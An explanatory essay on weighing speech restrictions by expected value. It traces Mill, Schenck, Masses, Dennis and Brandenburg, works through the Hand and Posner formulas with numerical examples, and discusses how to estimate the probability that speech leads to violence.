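# Expected-value reasoning about speech restrictions

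## Two ways to decide whether speech may be restricted

People who must decide whether to restrict some kind of speech usually reason in one of two ways. They can estimate the harm the speech will probably do and what people would lose if nobody could say it, then compare the two. Or they can follow a rule, fixed beforehand, that forbids the comparison. Expected-value reasoning is an explicit version of the first approach that uses probabilities. American courts have argued over which approach to use for more than a century, mostly in cases about speech that might lead to violence or lawbreaking.

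A speech restriction is any measure by which someone with power over a speaker or a channel of communication punishes, blocks or removes what the speaker says. Speech here includes writing and pictures. The restriction can come after the speech, as a fine or a prison term, or before it, as when a post office refuses to carry a magazine. Restrictions usually cover a category of speech rather than a single sentence. A category is a class of statements that a rule treats alike, such as threats or general advocacy of violence. The breadth of the category matters a lot, because the same sentence can belong both to a large class that is mostly harmless and to a small class that is mostly dangerous.

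Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes of a choice, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a shop offers a three-year warranty on a washing machine for $30. The buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that the machine will break down in that time, and a repair would cost $200. Without the warranty, her expected repair bill is 0.05 × $200 + 0.95 × $0 = $10, so on money alone she should decline. She will actually pay either $200 or nothing, and if the machine breaks she will wish she had bought the warranty, but that does not make her decision a bad one at the time. By the same reasoning, a restriction on speech can be worth having even if most of the speech it catches would have hurt nobody, and it can be a mistake even if some of that speech would have got someone killed.

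A bright-line rule is fixed in advance, depends on a few easily checked facts, and leaves no room for weighing harms and benefits in the particular case. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a bright-line rule, because a police officer needs to know only the car's speed to apply it. A law against driving faster than is safe in the conditions requires case-by-case weighing, in which somebody decides each case by comparing its harms and benefits. Lawyers call this ad hoc balancing. It need not involve numbers, and most judges who do it never write any down.

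People who favour bright-line rules over case-by-case weighing can also care about consequences. Legislators may choose a speed limit of 50 after studying accident figures, then forbid the police and the courts to reconsider it for each driver. Someone who believes in expected value can therefore favour bright-line rules, if they produce better results than leaving each case to the people who would otherwise weigh it.

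### Mill's corn dealer

The standard illustration of why the particular case might matter comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Poor people often blamed corn dealers, who traded in grain, when bread was expensive. Mill held that the press should be free to circulate the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone may deserve punishment for delivering the same opinion to "an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer" or for handing it round that mob on a placard. The audience, its mood and its distance from the dealer's door differ between the cases, and they raise the probability of violence from very low to high enough to worry a magistrate, even though the content is the same. The placard example shows that Mill was not contrasting print with the spoken word.

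Mill denied that the people had any right to silence an opinion, whether one person held it or nearly everyone did, so he did not conclude that censors should weigh opinions one by one. Circumstances matter only when they make expressing an opinion "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". Mill set a stricter test for punishment in a footnote on tyrannicide, which he wrote after the British government had prosecuted publishers for defending it. The state could punish someone for instigating the killing of a tyrant in a specific case, but only if an overt act had followed and there was "at least a probable connection" between the act and the words. The corn-dealer passage does not require an overt act. Perhaps Mill asked for more with tyrannicide because he regarded its morality as an open question. He thus combined a fixed refusal to punish opinions with a judgment about circumstances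 once a speaker is urging people to act. American courts eventually arrived at a similar combination by an indirect route.

### Four American tests

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, but courts have never taken it to protect every utterance. Early in the twentieth century they mostly relied on the bad tendency test, which had its roots in English common law and let the government punish words that tended to harm public welfare. A judge applying the test had to consider the consequences of speech but hardly their probability, since words could be punished even if the harm was slight, remote or unlikely. Speakers also had no clear limit to stay within, because almost any harsh criticism of a war tends in some degree to weaken the war effort.

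Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced something closer to a probability in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Charles Schenck, an official of the Socialist Party, had some 15,000 leaflets printed for men drafted to fight in the First World War. One side of the leaflet said that a conscript was little better than a convict, though in form it recommended only peaceful steps such as a petition to repeal the draft law. Holmes, writing for the Court, upheld Schenck's conviction. He wrote that the question in every case was whether the words create "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress may prevent, which he called "a question of proximity and degree". He conceded that in ordinary times Schenck would have been within his rights to say all of it. This is Mill's point about the newspaper and the mob, with the war in place of the mob. Holmes himself compared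 Schenck's speech to falsely shouting fire in a theatre.

The clear and present danger test thus calls for an estimate of how likely and how near the harm is. However, Holmes set no threshold and did not demand much evidence. The prosecution did not have to show that a single man had refused to serve, and Holmes still wrote of the leaflet's "tendency". Field (2018), in *Brandenburg v. Ohio and Its Relationship to Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten*, adds that it is unclear whether the danger Holmes had in mind was one soldier refusing to enlist or the collapse of the whole war effort. The collapse would be far graver but is also far more remote. Without knowing which harm he meant, we cannot multiply it by its probability.

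Eight months later the justices divided over a second set of leaflets. The defendants in *Abrams v. United States* (1919) had called for a general strike and faced up to twenty years in prison. Justice John Clarke, for the majority, found that the natural effect of their actions was to "defeat the war plans of the Government", as Middle Tennessee State University's *Abrams v. United States* recounts. Holmes dissented, and Milestone Documents' *Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr.: Dissent in Abrams v. United States* quotes him as seeing only "a silly leaflet by an unknown man". According to Solomon's *History Speaks*, he would have allowed repression only where "an immediate check is required to save the country". In expected-value terms, Clarke looked at how much harm a strike would do, while Holmes looked at the small chance that these defendants could cause one.

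By then Holmes had also tightened his test. The law professor Zechariah Chafee had claimed in an article that *Schenck* was meant to end punishment for bad tendency. Milestone Documents says Chafee was mistaken about Holmes's intent, but that Holmes was glad to build on the mistake. The National Constitution Center says the *Abrams* majority used the clear and present danger test, while other accounts treat the ruling as a return to bad tendency. Since readers of the same opinion disagree about which test it used, the words "clear and present" probably did not constrain the judges much.

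Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, had tried a different approach two years before *Schenck*. The city's postmaster had refused to carry *The Masses*, a socialist magazine, saying it violated the Espionage Act of 1917, the wartime law that prosecutors also used against Schenck and Abrams. In *Masses Pub. Co. v. Patten*, Hand (1917) granted nearly everything the government said about consequences. He accepted that attacks on the war comfort the enemy, and that men who come to believe they are fighting for the selfishness of the rich will be more willing to disobey. He wrote that it would be "folly" to disregard the causal relation between hatred of a policy and forcible resistance to it.

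He then set the consequences aside and held that a writer violated the Act only by urging on others that it was "their duty or their interest to resist the law". The magazine had printed a poem in honour of Emma Goldman and Alexander Berkman, two anarchists imprisoned for opposing the draft, and had praised conscientious objectors. Hand thought that readers might well want to imitate such people, but the magazine had not urged them to, so he ruled in its favour. Formally, he was interpreting a statute, and he left open what Congress might do under its war powers. However, *Learned Hand's Seven Other Ideas about the Freedom of Speech* (Blasi, 2018) reports that in private letters he also defended the test as the best interpretation of the First Amendment. An appeals court reversed the decision.

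Of the American tests, Hand's comes closest to a bright-line rule. A judge can apply it by reading the magazine, without forecasting what readers will do. Blasi thinks judges and juries would find it harder to abuse than Holmes's test because it gives them less to speculate about, but speakers would find it easier to abuse because a careful one can deliberately cause serious harm without ever appealing to duty or interest. Field doubts that the line is so bright. Hand counted indirect urging as well as direct, which leaves judges a lot of discretion, and she finds his distinction between esteem for resisters and emulation of them unclear. She also denies that Hand's test protects speech better than Holmes's, since it lets the government punish advocacy of lawbreaking that endangers nobody. Blasi notes that Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* urged people to break segregation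 ordinances openly and peacefully, so it would seem to be punishable under Hand's test.

Hand himself began weighing openly in 1950, in the formula he wrote for the *Dennis* case. The present American rule is different again and comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some with guns, around a burning cross, with nobody else present except the news crew. Brandenburg said that if the government went on suppressing the white race "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy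 of force or lawbreaking only where it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

This incitement test contains both a line and an estimate. General advocacy of violence is protected, however hateful, and no judge may weigh its harm against its worth. When speech does aim at immediate lawbreaking, the judge must still decide whether the lawbreaking was likely. The Court gave no figure for "likely" and no measure of gravity, so on its face the test is the same for an imminent riot and an imminent trespass. Field, who worked on the case as a law clerk to Justice Abe Fortas, recalls that courts had sometimes talked of a clear and present danger of littering, and she now wishes the opinion had said more about how grave the evil must be.

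The legal scholar Gerald Gunther believed that *Brandenburg* derived from Hand's opinion in *Masses*. Field says that she and Fortas did not have Hand in mind, and that Fortas wanted to rescue Holmes's test from the courts that had misapplied it. Her account is good evidence about the draft but weaker evidence about the other justices. William Brennan added the language of imminent lawless action after Fortas had resigned, and Hugo Black and William O. Douglas wanted no danger test. Douglas had reviewed the earlier cases and thought the threats in them were "often loud but always puny".

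Mill's corn dealer is a convenient way to see how far the four tests diverge.

| Test | What the judge must decide | Probability or fixed line? | The opinion in a newspaper | The opinion before the mob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tendency | Whether the words tend towards harm | Neither, strictly: a direction without a size | Quite possibly punishable | Punishable |
| Clear and present danger | How near and how likely the harm is | Probability | Normally protected, less surely in a famine | Punishable |
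| Hand's test in *Masses* | Whether the words urge a duty or interest in breaking the law | Fixed line | Protected | Protected, unless the judge finds an implied call to attack |
| Incitement test | Whether the speaker aims at imminent lawbreaking, and whether it is likely | Both | Protected | Punishable if the speaker wants an attack and one is likely at once |

### Governments, platforms and moderators

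These tests constrain governments only. The rule in *Brandenburg* limits what "a State" may forbid, and a social media platform or a volunteer forum moderator is not a state. Under the First Amendment, either may delete a post that no American legislature could punish. Like the legislature, they still face the question of how much harm the post is likely to do and what readers and the writer would lose if it were deleted.

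Governments, platforms and moderators have very different powers, so their mistakes do different amounts of harm. A government can imprison people, and its bans apply throughout its territory. A platform can delete a post, show it to fewer people or close an account, but the speaker can still publish the same words elsewhere, perhaps to a much smaller audience. A moderator can do this only within one forum, whose members are free to leave. A mistaken removal therefore usually harms a speaker less than a mistaken conviction, and someone who reasons by expected value will accept weaker evidence of danger from a moderator than from a prosecutor. The difference in harm is sometimes small. The postmaster in *Masses* was a government official, but he only refused to carry a magazine. A very large platform can also repeat one mistake across millions of posts.

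The legal freedom of private bodies to restrict speech does not determine whether they should. Mill denied that the people had a right to coerce opinion "either by themselves or by their government", so he would have objected to a majority doing so even without a law.

A rule that looks only at a speaker's words may let the speaker outside the corn dealer's house go unpunished, which is a reason to weigh the likely consequences of speech instead. But weighing leaves judges free to predict disaster, and in *Abrams* they did so on the basis of a leaflet, which is a reason to distrust it. Whether weighing does better than a fixed rule depends first on what goes into the calculation and how well anyone can estimate it.

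## The formula: harm, probability, value and error

Judge Learned Hand stated the calculation in one sentence in 1950, when eleven leaders of the American Communist Party appealed against their convictions. Prosecutors had charged them under the Smith Act of 1940, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force or to organise a group that advocated it. The indictment alleged that they had conspired to organise the party as a group that would teach and advocate revolution, not that they had attempted one. After a nine-month trial in New York, the jury found all eleven guilty, and the judge sentenced ten of them to five years in prison and a fine of $10,000. The case is named after Eugene Dennis, the party's general secretary.

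The record contained little evidence of danger. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in his dissent (reproduced on FindLaw) that the defendants had taught Marxist-Leninist doctrine, and organised others to teach it, chiefly from four books that anyone could lawfully keep in a library.

Hand, by then chief judge of the federal appeals court in New York, had to apply the clear and present danger test. As vLex's *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)* points out, the government had offered no evidence that a communist revolution was a present danger. Hand was also reluctant to use the Constitution against legislatures; Blasi recalls that Hand, as a young lawyer, had attacked the Supreme Court for inventing an employer's right to escape limits on working hours. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, he asked how long a government that has discovered such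 a conspiracy must wait before it acts. He answered that courts must ask in each case "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies as much "invasion of free speech as is necessary to avoid the danger". Hand thought that it did here and upheld the convictions. His formula required judges to make, in every case, the kind of forecast he had kept them away from in *Masses*.

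The Supreme Court affirmed the convictions in June 1951 by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's formula as the rule in a plurality opinion, which had more support than any other but fell short of a majority. Three other justices joined it. Vinson conceded that the standard was "not a neat, mathematical formulary". Justice Felix Frankfurter also voted to affirm, but thought it unfair to reinterpret "clear" and "present" as meaning merely some appreciable probability. He would have left most of the weighing to Congress.

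### From a sentence to an inequality

Hand had already used similar reasoning about accidents. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, he treated an owner as negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, writes the Hand formula for speech in the same way. A court should uphold a restriction when

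B < P × L

B is the burden of the restriction, P is the probability that the speech will cause harm, and L is the size of the harm. P × L is an expected value with only one term, because the other possible outcome, no harm, adds zero.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading advocate of applying economics to law, expanded the formula in a 1986 article, *Free Speech in an Economic Perspective*. He divided the cost into two parts and reduced the harm according to how far off it is. On his version, a court should uphold a restriction when

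V + E < P × L / (1 + i)^n

V is the value of the speech that the restriction suppresses, calculated as the worth of the speech multiplied by the amount lost. Whether anyone can put a figure on the worth is a hard question, but the amount lost is a little easier to think about. A blanket ban suppresses more than a rule about where or when people may speak. A restriction aimed at one viewpoint also counts for more in V than one that burdens all viewpoints equally, because it puts that viewpoint at a disadvantage against the others.

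The amount of speech lost also depends on how easily people give up. Posner compares a restriction to a tax, which barely reduces the sale of some goods and nearly ends the sale of others. Someone who would join a protest downtown may not cross the state for it. He thought political speech was especially easy to deter because most of its benefits go to third parties. A citizen who helps others vote wisely improves the government for everybody but gains almost nothing personally. Advertisers will put up with more trouble to keep advertising because they keep most of the gain from it. Hammer finds this account useful but warns that it is plausible, not proven.

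E is the damage done by the mistakes officials will make in applying the restriction. It rises when the forbidden speech is hard to tell from valuable speech, when the evidence of harm is speculative, and when judges sympathise with the government whose critics are on trial. Hammer thinks E "may well be the most important term in the formula". If E is large enough, a court should strike down even a restriction on worthless speech, because officials will suppress other speech along with it.

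Posner lists many factors that affect P. He expects harm to be more likely when the speech is emotive, when the speaker intends the harm, and when the speaker appeals to the audience's self-interest. He expects it to be less likely when rivals can answer the speaker, when the public is well educated, and when political institutions are stable. Hammer objects that this comes close to withdrawing protection from any effective speech. The great civil rights speakers of the 1950s and 1960s would have scored high on P, because they called for immediate action, appealed to their listeners' emotions and self-interest, and spoke when many people feared unrest. A defender of the formula can correctly reply that V was high too, but a judge in Alabama in 1963 would have had to recognize that value for the formula to protect them.

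L covers all the harm the speech would do, including harm in the distant future. The last two symbols, n and i, reduce the weight of that harm for delay. Here n is the number of periods, usually years, between the speech and the harm, and i is the discount rate, the rate at which a harm counts for less with each year of delay. At 5%, a harm of 105 next year counts the same as a harm of 100 today. If n is zero (the harm is immediate) or i is zero, the divisor is 1 and the harm keeps its full weight.

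Delay enters the formula twice. Posner expects P to fall with time, since other people get a chance to argue back or take precautions. The discount separately reduces the weight of a future harm, even if the harm is certain to happen.

### A worked example

Suppose a town is deciding whether to ban a militant group's newsletter. In arbitrary units, the speech lost is worth 3 (V) and the expected harm from mistakes is 2 (E), so the ban's total loss is 5. The feared attack would do 1,000 units of harm (L) in five years (n), and the town discounts future harm at 5% a year (i). Since 1.05^5 is about 1.276, the attack's discounted harm is 1,000 / 1.276, or about 784 units.

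If the probability that the newsletter leads to the attack is 1%, the discounted expected harm is about 7.8. That is more than 5, so the town should ban the newsletter. If the probability is 0.5%, the discounted expected harm is about 3.9, and the town should leave it alone. The answer changes at the break-even probability, where the two sides are equal:

break-even P = (V + E) × (1 + i)^n / L = 5 × 1.276 / 1,000 ≈ 0.64%

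A small change in P can reverse the decision. At 0.6%, the discounted expected harm is 4.7 and the newsletter is permitted, while at 0.7% it is 5.5 and the newsletter is suppressed. The difference is one newsletter in a thousand, and detecting it reliably would require following tens of thousands of comparable newsletters.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability | Decision at P = 1% | Decision at P = 0.5% |
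|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64% | Restrict | Allow |
| No discounting (i = 0) | 0.50% | Restrict | Exactly even |
| Discount rate of 10% | 0.81% | Restrict | Allow |
| E rises from 2 to 5 | 1.02% | Allow | Allow |
| L falls to 500 | 1.28% | Allow | Allow |
| L rises to 1,000,000 | 0.00064% | Restrict | Restrict |

This sensitivity is less serious than it sounds. When the true probability is close to break-even, a wrong decision loses little. For example, if the probability is 0.7% and the town allows the newsletter, the expected loss is about half a unit. And if everybody's estimate lies between 5% and 20%, the town does not need to know which is right, because all of them are far above the break-even probability of 0.64%. The serious problem arises when reasonable estimates range from far below break-even to far above it. The town can then lose a lot by choosing wrongly, and the formula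 does not help it choose.

### Small probabilities of enormous harm

The last row of the table illustrates the best-known objection. A probability of about one in 157,000 is enough to justify the ban when L is a million, and one in 157 million is enough when L is a billion. No evidence about a newsletter could show whether its probability of causing a catastrophe is above or below such a figure, so whoever chooses L effectively decides whether the ban is justified. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on Hand's test also points out that, on this arithmetic, a small probability can justify suppression if the supposed harm is grave enough.

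Van Alstyne (1982), in *A Graphic Review of the Free Speech Clause*, drew the formula as a graph, with the gravity of the evil along the bottom and its probability up the side. A diagonal line separates protected from unprotected speech. At the trivial end he put an anarchist who urges a few half-interested citizens to trespass on a vacant lot, whom the state may punish only if the trespass is virtually certain. At the grave end he put homicide, where a bare possibility of the crime is enough. Van Alstyne admired the formula's reach and thought it could resolve nearly every free speech dispute, including whether a court may force a journalist to name a source. But he concluded that for serious evils it "virtually dispenses with any probability requirement". If the loss from restricting the speech stays the same, the required probability never reaches zero, but it becomes too small for evidence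 to matter.

Critics say this is what happened in *Dennis*. Vinson found sufficient danger in the party's discipline, "the inflammable nature of world conditions", uprisings in other countries and tense relations with communist states. Most of that evidence concerns the world at large and has little bearing on whether these eleven defendants could bring about a revolution in the United States. Douglas thought the question should depend on the communists' strength at home, and doubted that they could win an election in a single American village.

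Vinson answered that the probability of success did not matter, because even an uprising "doomed from the outset" would do enough damage for Congress to prevent it. He may have been right about that, but a doomed uprising is a much smaller harm than a successful revolution, so it needs a much smaller L. P and L have to describe the same event. Multiplying the probability of an attempt by the gravity of a successful overthrow gives a large number that is not the expected harm of either event.

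It is a bit unfair to blame expected-value reasoning for the result in *Dennis*, because nobody in the case estimated P even roughly. The trial judge told the jurors that if they found an intent to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit", the danger was sufficient as a matter of law, so they never had to consider how likely the harm was. Hand's formula also has no separate term for error, which should have been large in a 1949 trial of communists. Still, a formula's results depend partly on the people who apply it. If frightened judges can satisfy this one by naming a terrible enough harm, its protection will be weakest in the periods when speakers most need it.

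A second reply is that suppression also has a small probability of causing enormous harm. A government that may imprison the leaders of one party for their teaching might later do the same to its serious rivals. Justice Hugo Black, the other dissenter, accepted that unrestricted communication has dangers but called the First Amendment freedoms "the best insurance against destruction of all freedom". Anyone who gives full weight to a remote chance of revolution should do the same for a remote chance of tyranny, which belongs in E. Both sides of the inequality are then enormous and unmeasurable, so the formula no longer supports either banning the speech or allowing it.

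Posner's formula leaves out risk aversion. A risk-averse person will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a very bad outcome, as people do when they insure a house. Hammer suggests that the First Amendment is a national insurance policy against abuses of power, in which case the formula recommends too much restriction. This seems right for someone who fears the government more than the speaker. But many people in 1951 feared the speaker more, and for them risk aversion would have been a reason to restrict speech more.

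Van Alstyne considers a more practical remedy, a minimum probability below which no harm, however grave, justifies punishing the speech. He treats *Brandenburg*, which requires that lawless action be imminent and likely, as a rule of this type. The minimum protects some speech that an accurate calculation would restrict, but this drawback is worth accepting if people's estimates of very small probabilities mostly reflect how frightened they are.

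It also produces odd results. A man who offers an undercover officer $5,000 to murder his wife has created no danger, since the officer will never do it, but hardly anyone wants to let him go. Van Alstyne deals with this by leaving some categories of speech, such as criminal solicitation, wholly unprotected and applying the minimum to the rest. An expected-value reasoner can reach the same result by estimating P for the category, since offers to pay for a murder are dangerous as a class and the man did not know he was talking to an officer.

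### Discounting future harm

Posner's discount rate gives some protection against fears about the distant future. At 5%, a revolution thirty years away has less than a quarter of its full weight, and one fifty years away has about an eleventh. But discounting does little to limit the effect of enormous harms, because a judge who is free to multiply L by a thousand can easily outweigh a division by eleven.

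The reason for discounting is also open to dispute. Hammer explains i by analogy with interest on a loan, where most people will accept less in total to have their goods sooner. This is a reasonable account of how people treat money, but it is much less convincing for killings. At 5% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 2.65 deaths twenty years from now, and it is hard to see why the later victims should count for less. Uncertainty about whether the later deaths will happen doesn't justify the discount, because P already includes that uncertainty and putting it into i as well would count it twice.

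Posner's inequality may also treat harms and benefits inconsistently. It divides the harm by (1 + i)^n but does not discount V, although the benefits of speech can arrive late too, as when an unpopular argument takes decades to win people over. Unless V is already discounted, the formula is therefore tilted towards allowing speech. Someone may welcome that tilt, but ought to defend it openly rather than introduce it through the discount rate.

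Delay matters far more under the incitement test than under Posner's formula. Hammer reads *Brandenburg* as ruling out any appeal to future harm, so the same speech can go from punishable to protected if the expected harm comes a little later. In Posner's formula, a year's delay at a 5% discount rate reduces the harm's weight by only about a twentieth. The incitement test's sharp cutoff looks arbitrary if one cares only about expected harm, but a judge can usually tell whether a riot is about to start and has no comparable way to find the correct discount rate, i.

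### Better than nothing, or best?

Hammer points out that even if everyone agreed on all six inputs, the formula would approve restrictions that nobody should choose, because it compares a restriction only with doing nothing. If a blanket ban and a narrow rule would each cause a smaller loss than the harm it averts, both pass, even if the narrow rule suppresses far less speech. A judge would have to reject the blanket ban to minimise the loss to society, but Posner's inequality does not require this.

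In the newsletter example, with P at 1%, the ban loses 5 units of value and averts 7.8 units of harm, for a net gain of 2.8. Suppose the town could instead forbid only those issues that name people to attack, losing 1.5 units of value and still averting 6 units of harm. The net gain would be 4.5. The full ban also passes the test, so a council that tested only the ban would not learn that the narrower rule would gain 1.7 units more.

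Hand's sentence was better than the algebra here because it included the word "necessary", which has no counterpart in B < P × L. He asked whether the danger justified such invasion of free speech "as is necessary", and a ban is hardly necessary if something milder would avert the same danger. When Van Alstyne applies the sentence to the journalist with a secret source, he asks what other ways there are to get the information and what drawbacks they would have. Posner himself later published a formula for how strict a regulation should be, which Price (2009) reproduces with some amusement in *Free speech by the numbers*.

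The right-hand side of the inequality has a related flaw, because it counts the whole danger as removed by the restriction. Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions in *Dennis* while admitting that he had "little faith" they would stop the communist movement. If the newsletter ban prevented only half of the expected harm, its benefit at a 1% probability would fall from 7.8 to 3.9, and the town should drop the ban.

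Hammer's other structural objection is to Posner's use of audience size as a proxy for the value of speech (V). Posner applied this proxy to Skokie, a largely Jewish suburb of Chicago where a group of Nazis won the right to march in 1978. He thought V was small partly because refusing a permit there would have restricted one form of expression in one small area. Hammer doubts that the audience was small, since the march was likely to attract national attention. More importantly, a smaller audience means fewer people to provoke or persuade, so it should reduce P and L along with V.

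If the newsletter's readership halves and only V is adjusted, the loss from the ban (V + E) falls from 5 to 3.5 while the expected harm stays at 7.8, so the ban looks better than before. If L is halved as well, the expected harm drops to 3.9 and the net gain from the ban shrinks from 2.8 to 0.4. Because E has not changed, the smaller audience makes the ban harder to justify, which is the opposite of what Posner's shortcut implies.

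Posner also concluded that towns and states should have more power to suppress speech than the national government, partly because people can move away from a town more easily than from a country. Hammer compares this to letting each town pollute because the next one has clean air. Each town can justify a ban on the grounds that it does little damage while people can still speak elsewhere. But if every town adopts one, the result is a national ban, which none of their separate calculations would have justified.

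### What Posner claimed for the formula

Some of these criticisms assume that Posner was more confident than he was. In the 1986 article he wrote that the law's methods of handling evidence "seem pretty hopeless" for settling hard questions of political truth and consequence, and he included E partly for that reason. In *Pragmatism Versus Purposivism in First Amendment Analysis* (2002), he added that the costs and benefits of speech are not mainly monetary, that courts can rarely quantify them, and that long-run effects matter more than short-run ones. By then he preferred the word "pragmatic" to "balancing", because the image of a balance exaggerates how precise anyone can be.

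Posner also did not want judges to recalculate everything in every case. Once they have weighed a class of cases, he wrote, the result can become a rule that later judges apply, with fresh weighing reserved for marginal cases outside settled law. He allowed that a pragmatist might reject balancing tests for speech altogether if they gave judges too much discretion, though that was not his own view. *Free Speech Consequentialism* describes balancing as "both subjective and indeterminate". Posner could accept much of that criticism and ask what the alternative would do better.

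Hammer concludes that the formula, stated generally, is true almost by definition, since it amounts to telling judges to restrict speech when that does more good than harm. All the controversy is over which numbers to use. He still thinks economics can help judges frame a problem and identify what to consider, as long as nobody mistakes the result for an objective answer. Few scholars have tried to improve on the formula since. Hemel (2019) observes in *Economic Perspectives on Free Speech* that economic analysis of free speech has lagged while the rest of law and economics has flourished.

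Even without numbers, the symbols make it easier to see what people disagree about. Vinson and Douglas both thought a violent communist revolution would be terrible, so they largely agreed on the harm (L). They disagreed about its probability (P), and better evidence of the party's strength might in principle have brought them closer together. Black objected on different grounds, since he was prepared to grant that the speech was dangerous but thought the country had decided to accept that danger when it ratified the First Amendment in 1791.

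## Estimating the probability that speech leads to violence

Vinson and Douglas could disagree so widely about P in *Dennis* partly because neither said exactly what it was the probability of. It cannot simply be the chance that violence will follow the speech, since some violence would have happened anyway. In the formula, P has to be the rise in the chance of violence that is due to the speech:

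P = (probability of violence with the speech) − (probability of violence without it)

Suppose there is a 3.0% chance that somebody will attack a certain politician this year, and a hostile pamphlet would raise it to 3.2%. P for the pamphlet is the increase, 0.2 percentage points. An official who uses 3.2% instead overstates the pamphlet's danger sixteenfold. P could be negative if the pamphlet gives angry people an alternative to violence, though people who propose restrictions rarely consider this.

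The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2009), in *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, treats many free speech problems as problems of causation. Sometimes the cause is obvious. Nobody doubts that burning a cross beside a black family's home frightens them, and the argument is over whether the law may intervene. Causation is harder to establish for violence because somebody else has to decide to commit it. Schauer asks whether advocating terrorism, or publishing instructions for making bombs, causes attacks "in the sense of increasing the chances" of them. Smoking causes lung cancer in this sense, although most smokers never get it.

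Schauer also separates the effect of a single speech act from the effect of a class of them. If the statements in a category are alike, either effect can be calculated from the other. For example, if people post a claim 100,000 times and each post adds a 0.002% chance of an attack, the category adds two expected attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. A single post can therefore pose almost no danger even when the category is very likely to lead to an attack.

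Harm and value should be compared at the same scale, either for one post or for the whole category. If a ban on the category might prevent two attacks but would remove 100,000 posts, the two attacks should be weighed against the value of the whole debate, and one post's 0.002% risk against the value of that post. Risk also varies within real categories. A few statements, like the placard outside the corn dealer's house, may account for most of the risk, and the average for the category then describes hardly any of its members.

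### From attackers back to speakers

After an attack, reporters and investigators look at what the attacker had read and written. Suppose that in a country of ten million people, 100,000 have posted a particular hostile claim, including eight of the country's ten political attackers. Although most of the attackers posted the claim, only 0.008% of the people who posted it carried out an attack.

| | Attacked someone | Attacked nobody | Share who attacked |
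|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the claim | 8 | 99,992 | 0.008% |
| Did not post it | 2 | 9,899,998 | 0.00002% |

The probability that an attacker had posted the claim is 80%. The probability that someone who posted it would attack is 0.008%, or one in 12,500. Confusing the two means reversing a conditional probability, which in this example produces an error of a factor of 10,000. The error is this large because the base rate, the frequency of attacks in the whole population, is only one in a million. People who posted the claim were about 400 times as likely to attack as people who didn't, which gives the police good reason to be interested in the posts, but nearly all the people who posted it did not attack anyone.

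The same reversal is common in discussions of real attacks. The man who murdered ten black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 wrote a manifesto citing the Great Replacement, the theory that Western elites are deliberately replacing white populations with non-white immigrants. *Conspiracy to Commit* (Aziani, Lo Giudice and Shadman Yazdi, 2025) notes that the television host Tucker Carlson had mentioned the theory on air more than 400 times. UnHerd quotes a terrorism scholar who thought the massacre was "clearly motivated by the rhetoric of the Tucker Carlsons of the world". The manifesto is good evidence of what the killer believed. To estimate P, one would also need to know whether he had picked up the theory from Carlson, and how many of the millions who watched the programme did nothing violent.

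### Violence that would have happened anyway

Even 0.008% is too high if some of the eight would have attacked without the claim. If six of them would have, only two attacks are attributable to the claim, and P is 0.002% per person who posted.

Nobody can directly observe how many of the eight attacks per 100,000 people who posted the claim would have happened without it. The number can be estimated from equally angry people who never came across the claim. If they commit six attacks per 100,000, the excess is two. Studies that identify a causal effect are mostly attempts to find such a comparison group. Comparing posters with everyone who never posted the claim would probably overstate its effect, because people who post hostile claims were probably hostile to begin with. Non-posters commit only 0.02 attacks per 100,000, so almost all eight attacks would seem to be due to the posting.

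We also can't tell from an excess of two which two of the eight attackers the claim influenced, so people can argue about a single attack indefinitely even if the effect of the category is known. In 2011 a gunman wounded congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords and killed six people in Tucson, Arizona. Many people blamed Sarah Palin, whose political committee had published a map with crosshairs over 20 districts, including Giffords's. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten recalls, the gunman was probably mentally ill, and nobody ever showed that he had seen the map.

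In City Journal's *the stochastic terror lie*, a writer complains of similar treatment after a man attacked Paul Pelosi, the husband of the Speaker of the House, with a hammer in 2022. An opinion piece in *Scientific American* had linked the attack to the writer's reporting on Drag Queen Story Hour, which he had discussed on Carlson's programme a few hours before the attack. It also described the attacker as radicalised by QAnon, a conspiracy theory about Satan-worshipping paedophiles among leading Democrats. The timing is weak evidence that the programme influenced him, since somebody says something hostile on television almost every evening. But even if QAnon radicalised him, other speech could have influenced him too.

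Speech may also change an attack without causing it. A man already determined to kill somebody might choose a politician over a neighbour because of what he has read. The total number of attacks stays the same, so P for violence in general is zero, while P for an attack on a politician is positive. Whoever does the calculation has to choose one of these values of P and use the matching L.

### When no attack follows

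Most samples of hostile speech include no statement that led to an attack. Suppose researchers follow 3,000 similar statements and none leads to an attack. If each had a probability p of leading to one, the chance of seeing no attacks would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the researchers can rule out probabilities above about 0.1%, but not lower ones. Statisticians use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three, in which the upper bound on the probability of an event that never happens in n trials is about 3/n.

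Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the break-even probability. In the earlier example of the town and the militant newsletter, that was 0.64%, so about 470 comparable newsletters with no attack would be enough to show that a ban was not worth it. Researchers would have to follow each newsletter for five years, because the feared attack might take that long. In the version where the attack would do a million units of harm, they would need about 470,000 newsletters.

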